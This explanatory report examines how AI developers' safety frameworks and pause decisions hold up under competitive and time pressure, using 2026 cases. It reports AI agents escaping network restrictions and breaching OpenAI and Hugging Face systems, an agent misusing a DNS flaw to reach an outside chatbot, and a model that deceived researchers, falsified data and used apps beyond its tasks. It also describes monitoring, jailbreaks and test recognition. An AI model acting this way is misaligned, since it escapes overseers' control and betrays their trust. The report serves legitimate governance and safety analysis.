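# Formal decision processes for advanced AI, and whether they can work under pressure

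## What is a formal decision process, and what puts it under pressure?

A formal decision process is a procedure that sets out in advance what triggers a decision, what evidence it requires, who makes it and by when, and what happens next. In a rocket launch, for example, each station reports in turn before liftoff, and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. In recent years, AI developers and governments have begun to write such processes for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers are the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a developer's public document on how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. Most of these efforts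 are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to turn parts of them into law.

Events in 2026 tested these arrangements. Between May and July, AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that no human directed the individual steps. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, but not to halt, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

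### The decisions at stake

They arise in roughly this order:

1. Start a training run. Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Harm can begin here, before the model has a single customer. The UK government, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), pointed out that a dangerous model might leak, or that someone might steal it.
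2. Use the model inside the company. Developers often put their strongest models to work on their own research first, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that outsiders know far less about these decisions than about public releases. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) described governance of internal use as apparently absent. A year later Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, still saw only limited oversight from outside.
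3. Release it. Customers usually reach the model through the developer's own servers, so the developer can start with a small group and can restrict or withdraw access later.
4. Publish the weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it and strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. Researchers gain a great deal from open models, including for safety work, but this is the one step on the list that the developer cannot undo.
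5. Let it help build its successor. At the far end lies what Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as recursive self-improvement: an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote that no system had got there yet, but also that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Much lies between routine coding help and full autonomy, and a rule has to draw its line somewhere in that range.
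6. Pause, meaning a temporary halt to training, internal use or release until stated conditions hold.
7. Resume, all at once or piece by piece.

The UK government advised developers to take small, reversible steps before large or irreversible ones. This only helps if the decision process covers the early steps. Amazon, for instance, promised not to deploy a model past a critical threshold without safeguards, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no commitment to pause development and found it unclear whether "deploy" covered internal use. A developer can keep such a promise while it trains the model further and uses it to help develop the next one.

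### The parts of a process

Any process for these decisions has seven parts, even if its drafters didn't think about each one: a trigger, evidence, a decision-maker, a deadline with a default outcome if no decision is made by then, enforcement, overrides, and rules for changing the process.

The *trigger* is the event or measurement that starts the process. It is often a threshold, which is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which extra duties apply. The UK government wanted thresholds so specific that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also suggested lower "buffer" thresholds, so that developers act before a model reaches the level that worries them. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers treat a threshold as a point at which to withhold release or stop development, while others use a series of thresholds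 that call for increasingly strict safeguards.

The *evidence* is what the decider must have before deciding. It may include the developer's own tests, findings from external evaluators (people or organizations outside the company who test its models or check its safeguards), and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Then somebody decides. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and put one identifiable person's name on each decision, because when a committee shares responsibility, nobody tends to be held accountable if something goes wrong. The *decision-maker* also needs a *deadline with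 a default*, which is what happens if nobody decides in time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an example. Automated monitors watch models in training and page the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If the rule instead let work continue until someone proved the alarm true, the model would still be running after an inconclusive half hour.

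*Enforcement* is whatever ensures the decision is followed, such as a contract, a regulator's order, or a technical lock on the servers. It is currently weak. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything."

An *override* is a decision by someone with authority to set aside what the procedure would require. Allowing some overrides is sensible because no drafter foresees every case, but it matters whether they are recorded. An escape clause has a similar effect but is written into the rules from the start. It lets a party drop or weaken its commitment under stated conditions, often that a rival has not made the same one.

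The last element is the rules for *amendment*. Thresholds become outdated quickly in this field, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended ways to revise both their values and the measures they are based on. But a developer can use the same power to raise a threshold just as its model is about to cross it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a remedy from medical trials, where researchers write down what counts as a pass before they see any results.

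### Five pressures

Pressure here means anything that raises the cost of following the procedure at the moment it matters.

Competition is the pressure that developers mention most. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, as Bengio and colleagues note. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the game theory term for a situation in which each side gains by carrying on whatever the other does, though both might prefer that both slow down. Competition mainly strains the default, because waiting may lose customers, and overrides and escape clauses, because a rival's launch is an easy reason to use them.

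Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include speed limits on self-improvement, with an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve future ones. Anthropic's newest rule sets its own wait at 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributed the gap to pressure from investors and the race between laboratories. Amodei's reply is that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor at once, and that the company may lengthen it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that 14-day waits over six generations of models add up to 84 days. Competition can also raise standards. Amodei describes recruits who told other companies that they had chosen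 Anthropic for some responsible practice, after which those companies took more interest in it. This works for practices a company can advertise and sustain, and is less likely to work for a long wait that rivals do not share.

Time pressure means deciding sooner and with less evidence. In the OpenAI incident, engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody grasped its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that one case gives no general ratio, but it shows how far understanding can lag behind a first warning, even for people with full access. They propose that developers publish two figures for every new model: the time it took to build and the time an independent team took to check it. A widening gap would point to "review debt", their term for unresolved findings carried over from one generation of models to the next. There is reason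 to expect the gap to widen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

Financial pressure acts more slowly, and mostly affects the decision-maker and enforcement. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company that makes commitments on that scale is counting on revenue from models not yet built. It also usually pays the salary of the person who can say no, and often the outside evaluator's fee. Many of the possible harms would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders, so those harms barely show up in the company's accounts.

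For political reasons, officials may want a model held back, or may want it out before another country has one. Governments also depend on the companies they regulate for services and taxes, and in some cases are investors in them. This dependence may make it awkward for a regulator to use strong powers, and it supplies grounds for an override. Amodei calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", an argument that anyone facing an inconvenient pause can use.

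Unclear evidence strains the trigger first. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a clean test result may be weak evidence of safety. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed. The rules of a process can set in advance who bears the burden of proof. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" cyber capabilities, roughly the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. OpenAI tightened its controls although it had only preliminary results, which would not have met a trigger that required proof.

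### One model, two timetables

Larch, an invented developer, has a formal process for deciding whether to release a new model such as Larch 5. The process starts when a model solves more than 60 per cent of a fixed set of hacking tasks. External evaluators then get 28 days with the model. A named safety officer decides within a week of their report, and if the officer does not decide, the model stays unreleased. Nobody can open it to customers without the officer's digital key. The chief executive may override the officer by giving written reasons, which Larch publishes within a month. The board can amend the rules on 90 days' notice.

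Larch 5 solves 64 per cent. On day 24 the evaluators discover that its safeguards fail when a user splits a forbidden request across several conversations. They report this on day 28, and on day 30 the officer refuses the release. Engineers take nine days to repair the safeguards, the evaluators retest, and the officer approves the release on day 45. The process has delayed the release by about two weeks and caught a real flaw.

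Now suppose that on day 18 a rival announces a launch for the following week.

Somebody at Larch recalls that an earlier run of the hacking tasks gave 58 per cent and asks whether the process should have started at all. Management asks the evaluators to finish by day 21, three days before they would have found the flaw. The safety officer still decides, but the head of sales now attends the meeting, where people have begun asking for proof that the model is unsafe instead of proof that it is safe. A colleague suggests treating silence by Friday as approval, which reverses the default. Another proposes a "technical preview" for ten thousand customers and asks to borrow the key, arguing that a preview is not a release. The chief executive can override the decision, and the published reasons will appear weeks after the launch, when few people will read them. If none of this works, the board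 can waive its notice period and add an exception for cases where a rival has already released a comparable model.

Hardly any of this requires anyone to break a rule. Larch could ship the flawed model with its paperwork in good order.

### What counts as working

A process works under pressure if it changes what people do even when following it means giving up something they want, and if it can also let safe work proceed. The first condition excludes procedures that people ignore, or follow only when doing so is easy. The second is needed because a process that blocks everything would meet the first, but its owners would soon bypass or scrap it. The number of stops is weak evidence that a process works, because many stops may reflect either vigilance or poor work earlier on. Rosenbacke and colleagues think it is more informative to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, before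 any stop was needed.

Whether people followed a process is also separate from whether things turned out well. Larch might follow every step carefully and still release a model that causes harm no test revealed, or it might cut testing short and get lucky. When disasters are rare, that luck can last for years, so a clean record does little to show whether a process is sound. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have reviewers judge a decision by whether the deciders disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left the critic alone. Judging surgeons by results alone has a known side effect, which is that they can keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients.

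OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 does fairly well by this standard. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, and reported great cost and delay to its research. It resumed workloads one at a time, as each met the new security rules. It is harder to say how much of this was due to the written process. The slowdown on Astra followed from the company's framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But the first halt was a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI conceded afterwards that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", which suggests that alarm partly drove decisions that a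 procedure is supposed to drive.

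## How do AI companies decide whether to train and release a model?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each have written procedures for deciding whether to train and release a model, and people inside the company make the decision. The procedures differ in what triggers them and in how much they leave to judgment at the time. They cover release in more detail than training, though OpenAI has been adding more detail on training since the Hugging Face break-in.

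### Anthropic: thresholds and Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. It has four thresholds:

- Known chemical or biological weapons. The model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use them.
- New chemical or biological weapons. The model can stand in for the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whose scarcity is now the main barrier.
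- Sabotage. Staff rely on the model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly do lasting damage, for example by interfering with the training of its successors.
- Automated research. The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation.

"Double" here means two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power (more hardware times better algorithms) by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81. In July, Anthropic added that a model does not cross this threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. It did so because it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is not a sign of that. METR's November estimate, that Anthropic's models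 were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, compares progress with and without AI, so even a full doubling on that measure would not be enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Crossing a threshold does not stop anything by itself. Earlier versions attached a list of required safeguards to each level. Anthropic now recommends that every developer make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, but it has dropped its promise to meet such a standard whatever its rivals do. Its own decisions run through a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months:

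1. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. It covers all public models, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.
2. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and usually some trusted outsiders do too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment go ahead.
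4. They report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead leans heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the trust must both approve it.
5. Anthropic publishes the report and discloses each redaction. At least 200 employees receive the full text.

Risk Reports are not timed to model releases, so when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. For an internal model, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic concludes that the model poses significantly greater risks, and the model may already be in use by then. The next Risk Report must discuss whether the decision to release or use the model still seems reasonable.

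Outside review is required in two cases. One is when a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review, which may be public or private. Reviewers receive the report after the two executives have approved it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Their comments can embarrass the company but arrive too late to inform the executives' decision. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment and hopes that reviewers will eventually finish before the board and trust consider the report.

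Alongside the reports, Anthropic keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, including misconduct by staff or AI models. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic says it will "openly grade" its progress against them. It also promises to avoid lowering a goal simply because it cannot reach it.

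### OpenAI: High, Critical and a review at each stage

OpenAI has two frameworks in force. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out the chain already described, which starts with a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, applies parts of the earlier framework to legal duties in California and the European Union.

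OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the same requirement also applies during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model.

To assign a model to a risk tier, OpenAI starts with automated tests whose pass marks it sets in advance. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it. OpenAI therefore adds other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, and reaches a "holistic judgment". A model reaches the top tier in cyber offence if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack, or if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on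 them with no human help. If OpenAI accepts the remaining risk, it must write down why, and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning no longer hold, which gives a later reviewer something specific to check.

Astra went through this process within four weeks of OpenAI's first warning on 7 August. By 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced the company that Astra met the Critical threshold for cyber attacks, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI began selling it that month as GPT-6 Astra. A model that meets the Critical threshold therefore needs stronger safeguards, but a company that believes it has them can release the model.

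In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a broader procedure that divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to a new stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review, and OpenAI may halt training or withhold release if the evidence is insufficient. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives a detailed summary.

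During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's behaviour. Once employees use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, and first tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. For public release, OpenAI adds more tests, including some by third parties for the most capable models, and publishes the results in a "system card". The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at any stage, so it is unclear which decisions it reviews.

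### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind bases its procedure on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. A model that reaches an alert threshold in testing may be approaching one of these levels. The next step, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, is to send a response plan for approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust & Compliance Council. An outsider cannot tell from this wording which council will decide, or what happens if two of them disagree.

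Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, specifies which executives make the decisions and divides the review into three stages. In the first, "anticipate", staff compare the planned model with similar existing ones and, with outside experts where relevant, work out how it might contribute to a catastrophe. In the second, "evaluate and mitigate", staff usually test a version without safeguards, and the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate its risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. One scenario staff test for is a model that cheaply finds and exploits software flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find. In the third, "decide", staff judge the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and one of the two executives then asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves the model.

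Meta publishes a preparedness report with each major release, containing the test results and the reasons for its decision. If a model is likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than earlier ones, Meta also makes a preliminary assessment before trying it out on a small share of users, which covers a gap that Larch's managers tried to use.

Meta promises tighter security to prevent theft of a high-risk model's weights, but for a critical-risk model, the highest level, it promises this only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Cost can therefore limit protection where theft would do the most harm.

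| Company | Trigger | Decision-maker | Required action | Room for discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report every 3–6 months; extra analysis for a much more capable or riskier model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Assess the risks, justify them by the benefits, publish | Wide: no fixed safeguards for future thresholds |
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability; since November, each change of stage | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | "Holistic judgment" on levels; leadership may reject advice |
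| Google DeepMind | Alert threshold for a Critical Capability Level | One or more internal councils | Approved response plan | Choice of council and content of the plan |
| Meta | High or critical rating before safeguards | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Reduce risk to moderate before release; at critical, also before further development | The same executives rate the model and approve it |

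### The release that OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra is the main known case of a company holding back a finished model because of its own tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026. The company expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which drew on a Wall Street Journal report. But in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, such as using apps without permission. These faults matter more in a model meant to work unsupervised, because nobody is watching each step.

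Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the new model that OpenAI shelved fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). It is unclear who made the final decision to shelve the model, or whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it.

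OpenAI cancelled the successor to GPT-6 Astra because of how the model behaved. The High and Critical levels do not explain the decision, because they measure what a model can do, and GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale with a Critical rating only weeks earlier. In August OpenAI had announced that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. On 28 September, the day the cancellation became public, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company added that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The clearest published provision for withholding a model because of its behaviour came seven weeks later, in November.

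So the best example of a company saying no probably owes more to its managers' judgment than to a procedure fixed in advance. OpenAI may have had detailed internal standards that it did not publish. If so, outsiders could not check whether it applied or waived them.

OpenAI's sacrifice was also moderate. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and had launched two other GPT-6 models the week before. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). The company did give up a product launch and some weeks, which is real evidence under the test of whether it gave up something it wanted. A company with no other recent model to sell would face a harder choice.

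### The halts to training

OpenAI also stopped training several times. In July, right after the break-in, it paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. The two-week halt to reinforcement learning followed. In August, OpenAI's largest planned run was also on hold, and it had not said when the run would resume, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

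A review tied to release would have done little about the original incident. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

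An early test of the new arrangements came on 20 September, when an agent in training, working on a search task, exploited a faulty setting in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the job stopped two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

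The detection was quick, but the stop was slow by the standard OpenAI had announced a month before. The 30-minute limit applied if the alert counted as a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI now has a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which removes the technical delay, but somebody still has to give the order. The longer halt is better evidence that the company will act, because it lasted eleven days and covered the most capable models, even though the event behind it was far smaller than the July break-in.

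By 23 October, OpenAI was writing about "resuming frontier training with stronger defenses" in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It is unclear whether this included the large training run on hold since August. In its November account, OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

### Should a company hold this decision at all?

Under Anthropic's policy, two employees judge whether a model's risks "are justified by their corresponding benefits to the world". Critics of private control object that nobody outside the company chose these people to weigh the world's interests, and that even conscientious executives are making a decision in which their employer has a large stake.

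Anthropic and OpenAI both support some outside role in these decisions. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to strengthen public institutions so that those institutions can test models before deployment. This is a more modest request, because an institution can test a model without having the power to block its release.

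The usual reply is that the developer knows the model best and can act fastest. Its staff have the training records, can test versions without safeguards and may have worked with the model for months. In September they were examining an agent's escape within about 18 minutes, and an outside regulator could hardly have responded as quickly. Waiting can also do harm. OpenAI argues that the world is in a "defender's window", a short period when AI can give defenders of computer systems an advantage over attackers, and a slow approval would use up some of that time.

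A developer's knowledge of its own model is a weaker reason to trust its judgment than it seems. OpenAI knew the model that broke into Hugging Face better than anyone else, and still misjudged it badly enough to leave it unmonitored. An outside tester would have known less about the model, but would also have had less reason to assume it would behave well. Much of a developer's advantage comes from its access to the model, which it can share with outside testers.

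An agent loose on a network can do damage in minutes, which is a good reason to let a company stop a model without asking anyone. The need for speed is a much weaker reason to let the company alone decide to release one. Few releases are so urgent that they cannot wait for a second opinion, and if defenders need a model quickly, the company can give it to them first. A developer could therefore keep the right to halt its own work at any moment, but need an outsider's agreement to start a much more dangerous training run or release the resulting model. This would delay the release of some safe models, and the outsider would need enough access and expertise to disagree with the company on the merits.

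## Can the evidence be ready before the decision?

Anyone making a decision about a frontier model, inside or outside the company, needs evidence by a certain date. Much of that evidence now arrives late, and some of what arrives on time is hard to interpret, partly because of how testers conclude from a score that a model has crossed a threshold.

### From a score to a finding

A threshold usually begins as a description of something harmful that a model could do. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes the example of a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, for no more than human experts would cost. Nobody can measure that directly, so METR uses a proxy. The model crosses the threshold if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Testers must also try to draw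 out the model's best performance, because a careless test makes a model look safer than it is. The template schedules light checks each time effective computing power doubles, and before the model gets new tools or more teams can use it. A full assessment comes before the model goes on sale.

Interpreting the scores also takes judgment, as the biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrate. At the High level, OpenAI asks whether a model could help novices create a known biological threat. It uses four tests of laboratory troubleshooting because it thinks a lack of practical laboratory skill is a main obstacle for novices. One test has 322 virology questions, on which 36 human experts averaged 22 per cent. OpenAI set the pass mark at 31 per cent, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores, and Astra scored 56 per cent. Another test has 60 questions and a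 pass mark of 80 per cent. Astra scored 63 per cent but refused to answer many questions. Its score rose to 90 per cent when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, so whether it passed depended on how OpenAI treated refusals.

OpenAI used the more cautious count, which put Astra above the mark on three of the four tests. It suspects that two of those three have become too easy to be informative. It still treated Astra as High as a precaution, and said that studies of people working in real laboratories might change that conclusion.

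For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four tests, three of them new. It had difficulty setting pass marks for the new ones, and settled on them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short on all four tests. OpenAI says it was already working on the replacements before it began testing Astra, which matters because changing tests just as a powerful model arrives invites suspicion. Astra also fell far short on the two tests that OpenAI retired, so the change did not affect the result.

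### Less time to test

According to *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an unsigned online overview, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing for some models from weeks to days. The record for Astra is firmer. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days to test it, only two of them with fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. Apollo's results looked good. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo declined to treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because it had so little time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was also short of time and could not complete its tests of how easily monitors can follow Astra when the model works as an agent.

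A short window also leaves little time for a second round of testing. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, its experts needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own testing confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's account to rely on.

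Automation can save some time. OpenAI used AI systems to attack Astra's safeguards, and one measured part of that effort took about 200,000 hours of chip time. So far, automation has helped less with the slower work of interpreting strange results. Meanwhile, OpenAI released two smaller GPT-6 models 19 days after Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have come out in between. An evaluator who needs three months for a thorough study may now finish after the developer has replaced the model. Drug reviewers who work to fixed deadlines face similar time pressure.

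### Where exactly is the line?

A vague threshold causes little trouble until a model comes near it. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyber offence involves unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". While models were weaker, nobody had to decide how many systems count as "many", or how well defended a "hardened" one must be.

OpenAI's experts had Astra try to break into a web browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it without giving hints. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the version people actually use. Astra took another 12 hours to break into that version. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

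Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra before release, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, in some cases by using previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra's success rate on "Hard" challenges was 39 per cent, up from 17 per cent for its predecessor, but both models scored zero on the top "Elite" class.

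Irregular and OpenAI may have meant different things by "hardened", and it is unclear whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" systems. The threshold therefore doesn't meet the UK government's standard that several observers with the same information would agree. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, which required it to strengthen its safeguards. A company in more of a hurry could have interpreted the same results the other way without breaking its own rules.

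A similar argument may arise over self-improvement. Astra solved 78 per cent of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI still rated it below High for self-improvement.

### When nobody can rule the risk out

A developer can also act before it knows whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 could provide such help, but it could not rule it out, so it activated the safeguards. These were tighter security against theft of the model's weights, and protections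 aimed at a narrow set of requests about such weapons. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed at the lower level.

Under this approach, an unclear result triggers the safeguards instead of letting the model proceed without them. OpenAI acted on the same principle in August and began pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the company's stricter security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

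Anthropic had the easier choice because it had prepared the safeguards in advance, expected them to affect few customers, and could still release the model. Its example is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would halt a profitable model on suspicion alone. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence because they delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Precautionary ratings also become less informative if no developer can rule out the High level for any new model, because a High rating then no longer distinguishes one model from another, and the dispute moves to the next threshold.

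### Tests that models outgrow

A test is useful only while strong and weak models score differently on it. OpenAI retired two of its hacking tests before Astra's release because recent models had come too close to full marks. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in part of a web browser into working attacks, Astra scored 100 per cent even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. Part of that score may have come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

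Harder tests take a long time to build. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months on Zero Energy, AISI's toughest simulated company network. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that they left no deliberate way into the network, and that AISI expected it to hold "for a lot longer" than it did. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the test's success rate can no longer distinguish between the two strongest models.

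In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the newer rate, if a test takes five months to build, models will be able to complete tasks about twice as long by the time it is ready.

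Astra also sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Apollo found signs of this in 41 per cent of samples at one setting and 51 per cent at another, so Apollo gave less weight to its favourable results.

### What outsiders knew about Astra, and when

| Date in 2026 | Days from release | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −27 | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical cyber capability |
| 1 September | −2 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient |
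| 3 September | 0 | OpenAI releases Astra, with a summary of outside tests |
| 9 September | +6 | OpenAI adds limitations to its alignment results |
| 28 September | +25 | AISI compares Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations with those of earlier models |
| 1 December | +89 | AISI reports that Astra beat Zero Energy |

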